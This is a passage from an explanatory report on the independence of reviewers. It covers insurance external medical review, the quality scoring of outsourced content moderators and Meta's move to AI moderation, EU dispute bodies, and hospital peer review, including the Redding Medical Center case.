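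California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates most health coverage in the state, contracts with the review firms itself. Maximus has been doing the reviews, and DMHC's *Introduction of a New Independent Medical Review Organization* (2025) announced that a second firm, MMRO, would take a share of them from January 2026. Patients pay no fee, because the California Legislature's *AB 55* (1999) put the cost on health plans as a group. For a standard review by one doctor, MMRO charges $670, according to the fee schedule attached to the announcement, and Maximus charges $726, according to DMHC's *Notice of Rate Changes for Independent Medical Reviews* (2025). Each firm's fee is the same whether the patient or the health plan wins.

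The federal standards also bar conflicts of interest on both sides. A review firm cannot own, or be owned by, an insurer or a trade association of insurers or doctors. Neither the firm nor the individual doctor may have a material professional, family or financial conflict with the insurer, the patient, the treating doctor, the hospital or the maker of the disputed drug.

Large employers that fund their own health plans mostly use a different system, in which the plan hires the review firms. CMS's *Standards for Self-Insured Non-Federal Governmental Health Plans and Health Insurance Issuers* (2017) confirms that private employers' self-funded plans must use this system. The plan must contract with at least three accredited firms and rotate cases among them, and it cannot offer incentives based on how likely a firm is to support denials. The plan also decides whether a patient's request qualifies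 for review.

Rotation stops the plan from sending a difficult case to a friendly firm. But the plan still picks all the firms and can let a contract lapse. If a firm lost its contract after ruling for too many patients, it would have trouble proving that its rulings were the reason.

Firms in the state systems may also want insurers' business. NAIRO, the review firms' trade association, has told regulators that its members' reviews are central to both internal and external appeals. A firm could therefore work for an insurer on internal appeals and later judge that insurer's denials in external appeals. Whether this counts as a "material" conflict depends on how regulators interpret that word.

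Nobody appears to have published a study of whether firms that depend on insurers for repeat business decide differently. The data would be hard to get. Only four states publish their external review decisions, according to *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*, in the trade outlet Becker's. Those decisions can't answer the question alone, because insurers can't choose the reviewer in state systems. Firms hired by employers' plans must keep records for six years but have to show them only to the patient, the plan and regulators. With those records, researchers could compare how the same firm decides similar cases when a plan hires it and when the insurer can't choose the reviewer, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat. The court-expert experiments give some reason to suspect a bias, but its size is unknown.

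### How few patients appeal

KFF, a health policy research organisation, publishes the most complete figures on appeals. The table combines its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Marketplace plans are plans people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Medicaid is the public programme for people on low incomes.

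| Denials | Share appealed to the insurer | Share of those appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Marketplace, claims after treatment, 2024 | under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2025 | not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, 2025 | not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace, prior authorization, 2025 | not reported | 43% |

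The 2024 Medicare Advantage figure counts partial wins and covers the whole market, while the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers. The two figures therefore do not show that appeals became less successful.

External appeals are far rarer. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients took at least 5,881 to external review, or roughly one in 14,500. Most of the denials probably didn't qualify, since only about 5% of the reasons insurers gave concerned medical necessity. Even if only 5% of the denials qualified, about one in 700 of those reached an outside doctor. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they had a right to external review.

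Patients who do get an outside review often win. DMHC's *2024 Annual Report* covers 3,477 completed reviews of California health plans' decisions. Outside doctors overturned 51% of the denials and upheld 27%, and insurers reversed the other 22% themselves before a decision. In New York, reviewers overturned 46.7% of 51,394 denials between May 2019 and December 2025, including 78.4% of those for home health care, according to research by Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues described in MHANYS's *Huge rates of insurance denials get overturned by independent review experts*. Healthcare Dive reports that New York's yearly overturn rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025.

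### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses. It can differ greatly from the share of all denials that are wrong, because patients choose which denials to appeal. New York's figures therefore don't establish that insurers there get about half of their denials wrong.

Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 claims. At each one, 100 patients appeal, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes overturns 60 of the denials.

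| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 100 | 600 |
| Wrong denials appealed and overturned | 60 | 60 |
| Correct denials appealed and upheld | 40 | 40 |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 60% |
| Error rate among all denials | 10% | 60% |
| Share of wrong denials corrected | 60% | 10% |

At Insurer A, patients with a good case are much more likely to appeal than those without one. At Insurer B, one patient in ten appeals whether or not the denial was wrong. The overturn rate therefore matches the error rate only at Insurer B.

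The real figures leave the same uncertainty about how many denials were wrong. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, about 9% of all denials were successfully appealed. The error rate was about 9% if every unappealed denial was correct, and about 98% if every unappealed denial was wrong. Even the lower figure assumes that each reversal corrected an error, but KFF points out that some reversals may have happened because the first request lacked documents.

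*Variation in medical claim denials*, a 2026 study of claims records, looked at all denials, whether or not anyone formally appealed, and found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 58.5% of their initial denials of inpatient claims. The rate may be this high because a hospital that has already treated the patient has its own money at stake and staff to pursue it. The study can't show how many of the remaining denials were correct.

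Comparisons between insurers have the same problem. In California, outside doctors overturned 66% of Blue Shield's medical-necessity denials but only 24% of Kaiser's, and Blue Shield had about 16 times as many reviews per member. Kaiser may make better decisions, but it also generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. Its doctors may therefore be less likely to request treatment that the plan would refuse, and treatment that no doctor requests is never recorded as a denial.

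A California bill from 2025, SB 363, would fine insurers for each denial overturned or reversed in these reviews above a threshold (California Legislature, 2025). The bill sets that threshold at half the reviews in a category. Insurers A and B would face the same fines, although B made six times as many errors.

### Two review systems in California

California also has independent medical review for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treating injuries at work. Its reviewers overturned 10.2% of denials in 2025, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026). The comparable figure for health plans in 2024 was about 65%, excluding cases in which the insurer reversed its own denial. Maximus ran the reviews in both systems, so a difference between review firms cannot explain the gap.

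In *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*, Young and Bullis (2026) use treatment guidelines to explain the high rate of upheld denials. They work for the California Workers' Compensation Institute, a research body whose members are insurers and self-insured employers. In workers' compensation, only a doctor can deny or reduce a treatment request, and that doctor mainly uses the state's official treatment guidelines, which the outside doctor must also apply. Young and Bullis take the high rate as a sign that the original decisions follow the evidence.

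Two doctors with the same guidelines should agree most of the time. Their agreement shows that they read the guidelines the same way, but it doesn't show that the treatment was wrong for the patient. More detailed guidelines did not obviously increase agreement. Reviewers upheld 92.5% of drug denials in 2016 and 89.4% in 2018, after the state added guidelines on opioids and chronic pain and an official drug list. Those changes may also have discouraged the weakest requests, which would lower the share of denials upheld.

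The two systems also receive different kinds of cases. Maximus issued about 152,000 decision letters in workers' compensation in 2025, about 44 times the number of health plan reviews in 2024. Injured workers usually have a lawyer who files for them, and they can go to outside review without first losing an internal appeal. The top 1% of doctors, 81 people, accounted for 42% of the disputed treatments. More weak cases reach review when lawyers file routinely, whereas health plan patients who have already lost one appeal are more likely to continue if their case is strong.

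The kind of treatment in dispute probably matters less. Even for consultations and similar services, the category where workers did best, reviewers overturned only about 20% of denials. The guidelines and the difference in who files both seem likely to contribute to the gap, but we can't tell from the published figures how much each one matters.

### Time pressure at independent firms

A review firm that is independent of the insurer can still have a reason to hurry. If the firm is paid a flat fee per case, it keeps more of the money when its doctor spends less time on the case.

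Software may add to that pressure. In a position statement, NAIRO (2026) accepts that AI can sort the records, match them to guidelines and write a first summary, as long as a qualified person makes the final decision. It wants reviewers trained to question the software's output, and says its members will not compete on "the latency of a rubber stamp". But the statement sets no minimum time for a review. If the doctor reads only the summary, the outside review could have the same weakness as Cigna's process, even if the doctor has no conflict of interest.

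### What the insurer risks by denying a claim

External review helps the patients who use it. In 2024, about 2,500 Californians got the treatment or payment they wanted through it. One was a child whose parents faced a bill of more than $16,000 after he was treated in the hospital for two days for a swollen mass on his neck. The outside doctor found that the stay had been necessary.

Regulators sometimes have to enforce even binding decisions. California gives insurers that lose a review five working days to pay for past care or authorise future care. The DMHC fined Anthem Blue Cross $690,000 for paying late.

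The prospect of an outside review may also make insurers more careful. In 22% of the California cases, the insurer reversed its denial after the patient asked for a review but before the outside doctor ruled. New evidence may explain some of those reversals, but others suggest the insurer did not want to defend its decision.

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an internal appeal, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at the internal appeal, which could explain why patients win more often than in Medicaid or marketplace plans. Centene's figures fit this explanation, since in 2025 the company reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% in its marketplace plans. UnitedHealth's figures fit less well, because it reversed 81% in Medicaid managed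 care, where outside review is not automatic.

External review seems less likely to discourage the original denials. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses many $1,000 claims, one in 700 reaches an outside doctor, and the insurer loses every time. Each loss costs it the $1,000 it already owed plus a $726 review fee. Averaged over all the denials, that is about $2.50 each, which is a very small deterrent, though fines and bad publicity could raise the cost.

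### Checking denials that nobody appeals

Automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage depends on someone first appealing the denial, and nobody appealed 88.5% of denials in 2024. More independent reviewers would not help those patients, because the reviewers never see their cases.

A regulator could check a random sample of denials, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings, by sending them to outside doctors. At Maximus's standard fee, reviewing 1,000 medical-necessity denials would cost $726,000. A sample that size would be enough to estimate an insurer's error rate to within about three percentage points, not counting the reviewers' own mistakes. The insurer wouldn't know in advance which denials the regulator would pick, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

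## Outsourced content moderators

Social media companies already re-check a sample of their content moderators' decisions, as regulators could do with insurance denials. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and many work for outside contractors. But the platform both writes the rules and judges whether moderators have applied them correctly. A moderator's accuracy score therefore measures how often they agree with the platform, which can differ from how often they are right.

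### From platform to contractor to moderator

The platform pays a contractor, which hires, pays and schedules the moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used Accenture, Cognizant, Sama in Nairobi and Covalen in Dublin, among others. Cpl's *Covalen recognised as best in class managed service* (2020), a marketing document, describes one such arrangement. Cpl began recruiting moderators for an unnamed social media company in 2010. In 2013 Covalen started running the service with 15 employees, who followed the client's guidelines.

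Moderators mostly see posts that users have reported or that an AI classifier has flagged as possible rule violations. For a moderator, approval means leaving a reported post up or confirming a removal the classifier has already made.

People increasingly check moderation software's decisions instead of deciding cases themselves. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, write that automated systems now decide essentially every item within their scope, unless the law requires human review. People sample those decisions, estimate how many were right and report the figure to managers and regulators.

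### A moderator's shift

Most of what outsiders know about quotas comes from moderators, who take a risk by talking. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former Cognizant employees in Phoenix. All had signed agreements not to discuss their work or even acknowledge that Facebook was the client. The agreements are meant to protect moderators from angry users and keep users' data private, but they also stop moderators from telling the public about mistakes.

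The required pace varies a good deal:

- Former YouTube moderators, some of whom sued the company, said they had to review 100 to 300 items a day with an error rate of 2 to 5%, according to Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*. Over eight hours, that allows between a minute and a half and five minutes per item, including the time it takes to watch a video.
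- Sama's moderators in Nairobi had 50 seconds per item and earned about $1.50 an hour, according to workers' accounts in Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*. Someone who used all 50 seconds every time would get through 576 items in eight hours without a break.
- In Brazil in 2024, workers on a project called Uolo had to classify 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, for about 0.45 reais each, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. Their queue mixed gambling, fake advertisements and politics.

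Uolo's workers had the most direct reason to hurry, since spending three minutes on a difficult political post cost them the fee for another one. No study of moderators shows as clearly as the patent office evidence that less time per case changes decisions, but 50 seconds is little time to look up a slang word or find out who is speaking in a video.

The platform then checks the quality of the work. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* explains that the company regularly audits a sample of decisions for inconsistent enforcement and gaps in its policies. YouTube reportedly limits errors to 2 to 5%. Newton's interviewees described a workplace where a few errors a week could get someone fired.

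### What the accuracy score measures

Agarwal and colleagues call a decision "correct" if it matches the platform's own standard and "wrong" if it doesn't. A moderator can therefore score well on this measure and still miss most of what matters.

Suppose a moderator reviews 300 posts in a day, and 12 of them break the rules. If she leaves all 300 up, she is right about 288, so her accuracy is 96%. That meets a 95% target, although she has caught no violations. An audit of 50 of her decisions would include only two violations on average, so her misses could easily be mistaken for bad luck. She can meet the target by approving everything only when violations are rare. In a queue where half the posts broke the rules, she would score 50%.

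A mistake in the rules is harder to find. Suppose a new slur against Roma people starts to spread, and the client's rulebook doesn't cover it. A moderator who recognises the slur and removes the post disagrees with the auditor and loses a point, while a colleague who leaves it up gets full marks. The scoring gives moderators a reason not to act on a real error they have noticed.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the same danger for the platform as a whole. The people who measure quality share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure. If the classifier, the staff who hear appeals and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way, measured quality goes up and fewer appeals succeed.

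Platforms have good reasons to want consistency. Users would get very uneven treatment if thousands of moderators each applied their own idea of hate speech.

The score also creates extra work. In an audit of 50 decisions, a moderator can make one mistake and still meet a 98% target. A second mistake puts her below it, so she has good reason to contest it. Some disputes will expose an unclear rule, but each one takes time from at least two people. A June 2020 report from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, found that disputes with quality-control reviewers took time and attention away from the work and contributed to a "rancorous atmosphere".

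### Who gains from which mistake

Platforms can suffer from removing too much or too little. Wrongful removals anger users, and people who sell or perform online can lose their income. Harmful posts that stay up drive away users and advertisers, and can lead to fines of up to 6% of global turnover under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms.

Platforms also make money from some harmful content. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish paper on platform transparency, cites leaked documents that put Meta's earnings from such content at about 100 billion kroner a year, or 10% of its global revenue. Meta points to its enforcement and states in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. A platform's financial interest probably depends on the kind of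 content, since scammers pay for advertising and people who post nude photographs usually don't.

The contractor has no obvious stake in whether a particular post stays up. It earns more by handling more posts and keeping the contract, so it needs to satisfy the client on speed and accuracy scores. If it asked for twice as long per post, it would look twice as expensive as its competitors. Moderators are therefore under pressure to agree quickly with whichever verdict the client prefers, whereas Cigna's doctors could deny a claim faster than they could approve it.

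### Error rates in the platforms' own figures

The NYU Stern report roughly estimated how many moderation mistakes Facebook made in 2020, when the company had about 15,000 moderators, most of them outsourced. According to VentureBeat's *NYU study Facebook's content moderation efforts are grossly inadequate*, the report's author, Paul Barrett, estimated that users and AI flagged more than 3 million items a day. Facebook had reported that its moderators got about 10% of decisions wrong, which would mean 300,000 mistakes a day. The estimate applies one average error rate to every kind of post and counts harmless mistakes along with serious ones.

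Meta's more recent figures are similar. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that about one in ten removals was wrong. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. These figures combine removals by people and software, and leave out harmful posts that stayed up. A platform can also reduce wrongful removals by removing less. The Danish paper cites research by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after changing its policies. Meta has said it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes.

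The DSA now requires large platforms to publish more. Reports on the second half of 2025 were the first to follow a common EU template, which has fields for the accuracy, precision and recall (the share of actual violations caught) of automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the overall figures for eight platforms.

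| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures resemble those of the moderator who left everything up, so they aren't necessarily contradictory. If violations make up no more than about 1% of the content that Facebook's systems assess, the systems can miss nearly half of the violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. YouTube's recall is so low that it may well reflect a different way of counting. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

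These numbers are hard to compare across platforms. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform could calculate it as the share of decisions that users failed to overturn, and could raise that figure by rejecting more complaints. Trujillo and colleagues found large gaps between the platforms' reports and the EU's public database of moderation decisions. YouTube reported acting on its own initiative about 30 million times against users' content for breaking its terms, while the database held about 170,000 such actions.

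The staffing figures in these reports are also hard to use, and nobody could work out from them how many cases a moderator handles in a day. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators but did not say what languages they work in. X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had in total. Facebook and Instagram share moderators, some of whom also handle posts from outside the EU.

### What successful appeals can prove

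*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and that about 30% of those complaints succeeded. As with insurance denials, this overturn rate is not the error rate.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a more limited use for such figures. When a platform reverses a removal under the same rules and on the same evidence, it admits a mistake, so there are at least as many wrongful removals as these reversals, even if few users appeal. In their example, a platform aims for at most 3% wrongful removals, makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. At least 4.7% were wrong, so it missed its target. That conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36% of the reversals happened for other reasons, such as new evidence or goodwill.

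This check is inexpensive and needs no new audit. But it can only expose a bad record, not confirm a good one, because a low number of reversals may just mean that few people appealed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the platform can also reduce the number by granting fewer appeals. The DSA does not require platforms to set an error target in advance, so there may be nothing to compare the reversals with. The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on an actual platform.

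### Meta moves the work from contractors to AI

In December 2025, Meta announced that it would shift much of its content review to large language models over the next few years, leaving people to concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult cases. On 19 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that Meta would soon cut back on vendors such as Accenture. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, gives a target of more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

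The contractors' staff have borne much of the burden. Outsource Accelerator's *Covalen layoffs hit hundreds as Meta shifts to AI moderation* reports that the second round of cuts in six months put up to 720 jobs at risk at Covalen in Dublin.

The Financial Times put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputes that cost is the reason. It says that in tests its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If human moderators get 10% of decisions wrong, the AI would get 8.7% wrong, which is a useful improvement. Human moderators can also be affected by fatigue at the end of a shift or worry about losing their jobs, while software is not.

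But Meta ran the tests and presumably judged the answers by its own standard. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If those reviewers misread a rule, the models may have learned the same mistake, and a test based on the same misreading would not reveal it.

Meta has also started using AI to estimate how much harmful content remains on its platforms. That estimate depends heavily on who labels the samples. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that involved nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If those changes can raise the figure by about half, replacing reviewers with AI could change it too, even if users see the same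 posts.

Some Meta employees think the rollout has gone badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their interviews with the Guardian. They described "skeleton teams" with half or two-thirds of their former staff, and AI that handles nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English. They also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional. Employees whose colleagues have lost their jobs to AI may not be neutral either, but the DSA's figures by language could eventually help to test their claims about languages other than English.

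### Dispute bodies that platforms pay and users choose

Article 21 of the DSA lets people in the EU challenge a platform's decision outside the company without going to court. They can take a dispute to any suitable body that a national regulator has certified. There are nine of these bodies. The platform generally pays for the review and must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the body's decision.

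The reviewers have far more time than a moderator does. ADR Center is one of the bodies, and its *Service Fees* describes a simple case as one that needs no more than two hours of professional work.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, planned at its launch to charge platforms €100 per dispute whatever the outcome, according to The European Correspondent's *You can now challenge content moderation on social media*. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, found that the centre's staff are paid the same regardless of how many disputes they handle or who wins (*Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe*, 2025).

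This arrangement removes the platform's power to choose its reviewer, but it may create a bias toward users instead. Users choose the body, and the body earns a fee for each case, so a body with a reputation for siding with users could attract more cases and more income. The published results can't show whether this happens, because the bodies receive different kinds of disputes.

From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe examined the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed in 52% of cases where the platform had removed a post and 63% of cases where the platform had left one up. Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those that involved a substantive legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute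 Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights.

Neither body's results give an error rate for platforms as a whole. More than a third of the cases the Appeals Centre examined came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on online safety and the media, and these groups presumably picked posts they thought clearly broke the rules. The Appeals Centre also judges decisions mainly against the platform's own policies, although it takes human rights into account. If a policy is bad, the Centre will often have to uphold decisions that follow it.

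The bigger weaknesses are in the first and last steps of the check, examining the case and acting on the result. The Appeals Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. When a platform sends nothing, the Centre can decide for the user by default, as it did in 7,378 cases, or 72% of all its decisions. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, and Eder and colleagues accept that some platforms have trouble tracking decisions through their own systems.

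A default win may achieve very little, since the platform can ignore it. User Rights calculates that cases ended in line with its decisions almost 90% of the time at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Appeals Centre got its start-up money from a trust that Meta created for a different reviewer, the Oversight Board. The trust cannot take back the one-time grant, and the Centre's founding directors were also trustees. In early 2025 one of them left the Centre's board, and three directors with no ties to social media companies joined. The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, concluded that the Centre is independent of both Meta and the trust. Gradoni and Ortolani, in *Vying for the Scales*, remain concerned about how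 the regulator certified the Centre. They asked for the file and received a heavily redacted version.

The Oversight Board reviews selected Meta decisions in depth. Meta set it up in 2020 with $130 million in an irrevocable trust, according to Gulf News' *Appeals centre to referee EU social media disputes*. The Board can overrule Meta's moderation decisions, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised to follow its rulings. It therefore has more power over the cases it hears than an Article 21 body does, but it doesn't rule on every eligible complaint, which the Appeals Centre is supposed to do.

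The trust gives the Board a good deal of independence, because Meta cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by withdrawing the money. That protection would weaken as the money ran out if the Board had to ask Meta for more.

The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which moderators and auditors have to accept. For example, it could recommend adding a missing slur to the hate speech policy, which would do more good than correcting one moderator's decision. But Meta decides what to do with the recommendations. By the end of 2025, it had responded to 326 of them and had committed to carrying out, or exploring whether it could carry out, 80%.

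## Hospital doctors who review their colleagues

American hospitals rely mainly on insiders to judge their doctors, whereas Meta's Oversight Board judges a company's decisions from outside. In clinical peer review, a committee of a hospital's own doctors examines a colleague's cases confidentially. It can restrict or end the colleague's "clinical privileges", the permission to treat patients at that hospital. Approval here means letting the doctor carry on as before.

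UCSD Health's *Medical Staff Peer Review* (2025), the policy of a university hospital system in San Diego, gives the purpose of peer review as "comprehensive, unbiased review". But the doctor under review may be the reviewers' friend, their business rival, or a surgeon whose operations keep the hospital profitable.

Most peer review does not lead to a doctor losing privileges. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, Levine and Wolfe's report for the campaign group Public Citizen, summarises a 2008 study for California's medical board that covered 245 hospitals, health plans and other organisations in the state. The most common reasons for referring a doctor were disruptive behaviour or impairment, poor technical skills and missing records. Committees usually tried counselling, training or observation before proposing formal discipline, and the process almost always took at least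 a year.

### Legal immunity and the 30-day rule

A surgeon who loses hospital privileges can lose their livelihood and may sue the colleagues responsible. In the *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986*, the U.S. Congress declared that the threat of damages "unreasonably discourages" doctors from taking part in peer review. The Act therefore protects reviewers from most claims for damages if they make a reasonable effort to find the facts, give the doctor a fair hearing, and reasonably believe that the facts justify the discipline and that it improves care. Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise.

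The Act also requires hospitals to report serious discipline to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that opened in 1990 to stop dangerous doctors from escaping their records by moving to another state. Hospitals must check it when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards, but patients can't use it to look up their own doctors.

A hospital must report a doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) if it restricts the doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, or if the doctor gives them up while under investigation or in return for avoiding one. The Health Care Blog's *Is Hospital Peer Review a Sham* (2009) mentions 29-day suspensions and leaves of absence as ways to avoid a report. Other ways are entirely legal. Under the NPDB's official guidance, *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, a hospital must report a doctor who is barred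 for more than 30 days from operating without a supervisor present, but if the supervisor only reads the records afterwards, the hospital should not report the arrangement, however long it lasts.

Levine and Wolfe cite a study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, 20% of which said they had used such alternatives more since the register opened. Some of these alternatives, such as extra training, may have been the right response to a minor problem. But 7% of the hospitals reported more resignations or voluntary surrenders of privileges, and 5% reported more suspensions of under 31 days.

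A hospital that repeatedly fails to report can lose its legal immunity for three years, but as of November 2008 none had. The Act sets a fine of up to $10,000 for an insurer that fails to report a malpractice payment, but no fine for a hospital that fails to report a suspension.

California closed some of these gaps in its own reporting law. The California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Bill Analysis* (2009) describes a rule that adds up all restrictions over 12 months, so a hospital cannot avoid reporting by imposing two 20-day suspensions. Deliberately failing to report could cost up to $100,000.

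### Redding Medical Center

In the 1990s, Redding Medical Center was in a Californian community of about 90,000 people, but its heart programme would have been large even for a university hospital. The hospital's owner, the chain Tenet Healthcare, demanded rising profits, and the hospital's managers earned more when the hospital beat Tenet's expectations. Eichenwald (2003), in *How One Hospital Benefited on Questionable Operations*, reports that the chief cardiologist, Chae Hyun Moon, performed more than 35,000 catheterizations there. In this procedure, a doctor passes a thin tube through a blood vessel to examine the heart.

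Moon also sat on the hospital's board and headed the committee that was supposed to review the quality of his own programme. According to court records, that committee met rarely, if ever.

An FBI affidavit estimated that up to half of the heart operations by Moon and the surgeon Fidel Realyvasquez may have been unnecessary. Levine and Wolfe cite a 2008 study that concluded that more than 600 patients had unnecessary heart procedures between 1995 and 2002. Some suffered debilitating injuries and others died. Lawyers for the two doctors denied that either had broken the law, and Moon's lawyer said that doctors can disagree about treatment.

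Other doctors at Redding noticed the problem early. Patrick Campbell, an internist, began to worry in 1993, when one of his patients had open-heart surgery that a surgeon had told him she did not need. Campbell had more reason than most to keep quiet, because Moon had helped him set up his practice and had promised more than $100,000 of Tenet's money towards it. He still took his concerns to the chief executive, who told him to mind his own business, according to papers that investigators obtained.

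In 1997, Campbell and three other doctors asked the next chief executive for an independent review. He said he would have to ask Tenet's lawyars whether it would breach patient confidentiality, and no review followed. A local cardiologist then asked each of the next two chief executives for the same review, but none took place.

In June 1999, state inspectors also found that the hospital was not regularly reviewing its heart surgery cases. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, found the same failing, asked Redding to correct it, and immediately accredited the hospital for three more years.

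A complaint from a patient's friend finally brought in the FBI. In 2002, Moon told John Corapi, a Catholic priest, that he needed an emergency triple bypass. Corapi went to Las Vegas for the operation, where a puzzled cardiologist asked what they were supposed to be bypassing. Redding's managers said that two other cardiologists had agreed with Moon, but would not name them. Corapi's friend Joseph Zerga, an accountant, then called the FBI, and agents raided the hospital that October.

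Redding's formal peer review failed at the first of the four steps, because the committee did not examine the cases. In the informal check, doctors examined charts, noticed errors and reported them, but managers whose pay depended on the hospital's profits did not act.

People who worked at Redding told Eichenwald that managers would have responded to clear evidence such as a high death rate. The death rate would have been a poor test for unnecessary surgery, because people with healthy hearts are more likely to survive an operation.

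### What Tenet paid

Tenet agreed to pay the government $54 million in August 2003, without admitting wrongdoing. Claims Journal (2004) reported that Tenet later set aside $395 million for more than 750 patients and relatives who had sued. Claims Journal's *Calif. Doctors Accused of Performing Unnecessary Heart Surgeries* (2005) reports that a further $5.5 million completed the federal settlement, and that Moon and Realyvasquez agreed never again to perform heart procedures on patients in Medicare and two other public programmes.

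The total, about $455 million, is nearly five times the $94 million that the hospital earned for Tenet in one year, according to CBS News. Tenet also had to sell the hospital. The federal health department's inspector general had moved to bar Redding from Medicare and other federal programmes. *OIG and Tenet Healthcare Corporation Reach Divestiture Agreement* (HHS Office of Inspector General) describes this as the first such case over unnecessary or substandard care.

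These are large penalties, but they came after a decade of warnings, and the managers who had ignored the earliest ones had already left.

Redding's rival across town, Mercy Medical Center, had less to lose by criticising Moon. In 1996, one of Moon's patients at Mercy had a stroke during a catheterization and died. Laboratory staff complained, and Mercy's doctors ruled that another doctor must monitor his work. After Moon objected, they settled for monitoring two cases and putting a letter in his file. Moon took out a newspaper advertisement announcing that he would stop admitting patients to Mercy, then filed a suit against the hospital that was later dismissed. Peer review at Mercy had at least begun to work, but the hospital lost a busy doctor's patients and was sued over even a mild sanction.

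### Patrick v. Burget

In *Patrick v. Burget*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988, the reviewers stood to gain by getting rid of the doctor they were reviewing. According to the decision, Timothy Patrick worked as a surgeon for the Astoria Clinic, a private group practice in Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000. In 1973 he turned down a partnership in the clinic and opened a competing practice. Most doctors on the staff of the city's only hospital were partners or employees of the clinic.

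The clinic's doctors stopped sending Patrick patients and sometimes sent them to a surgeon 50 miles away instead. They often refused to give second opinions on his cases or to cover for him, and then criticised him for lacking both. In 1979, a clinic partner complained that Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who then left the patient unattended. The complaint reached the state medical board, where another clinic partner chaired the investigating committee and drafted a letter of reprimand. The board withdrew the letter after Patrick challenged it in court.

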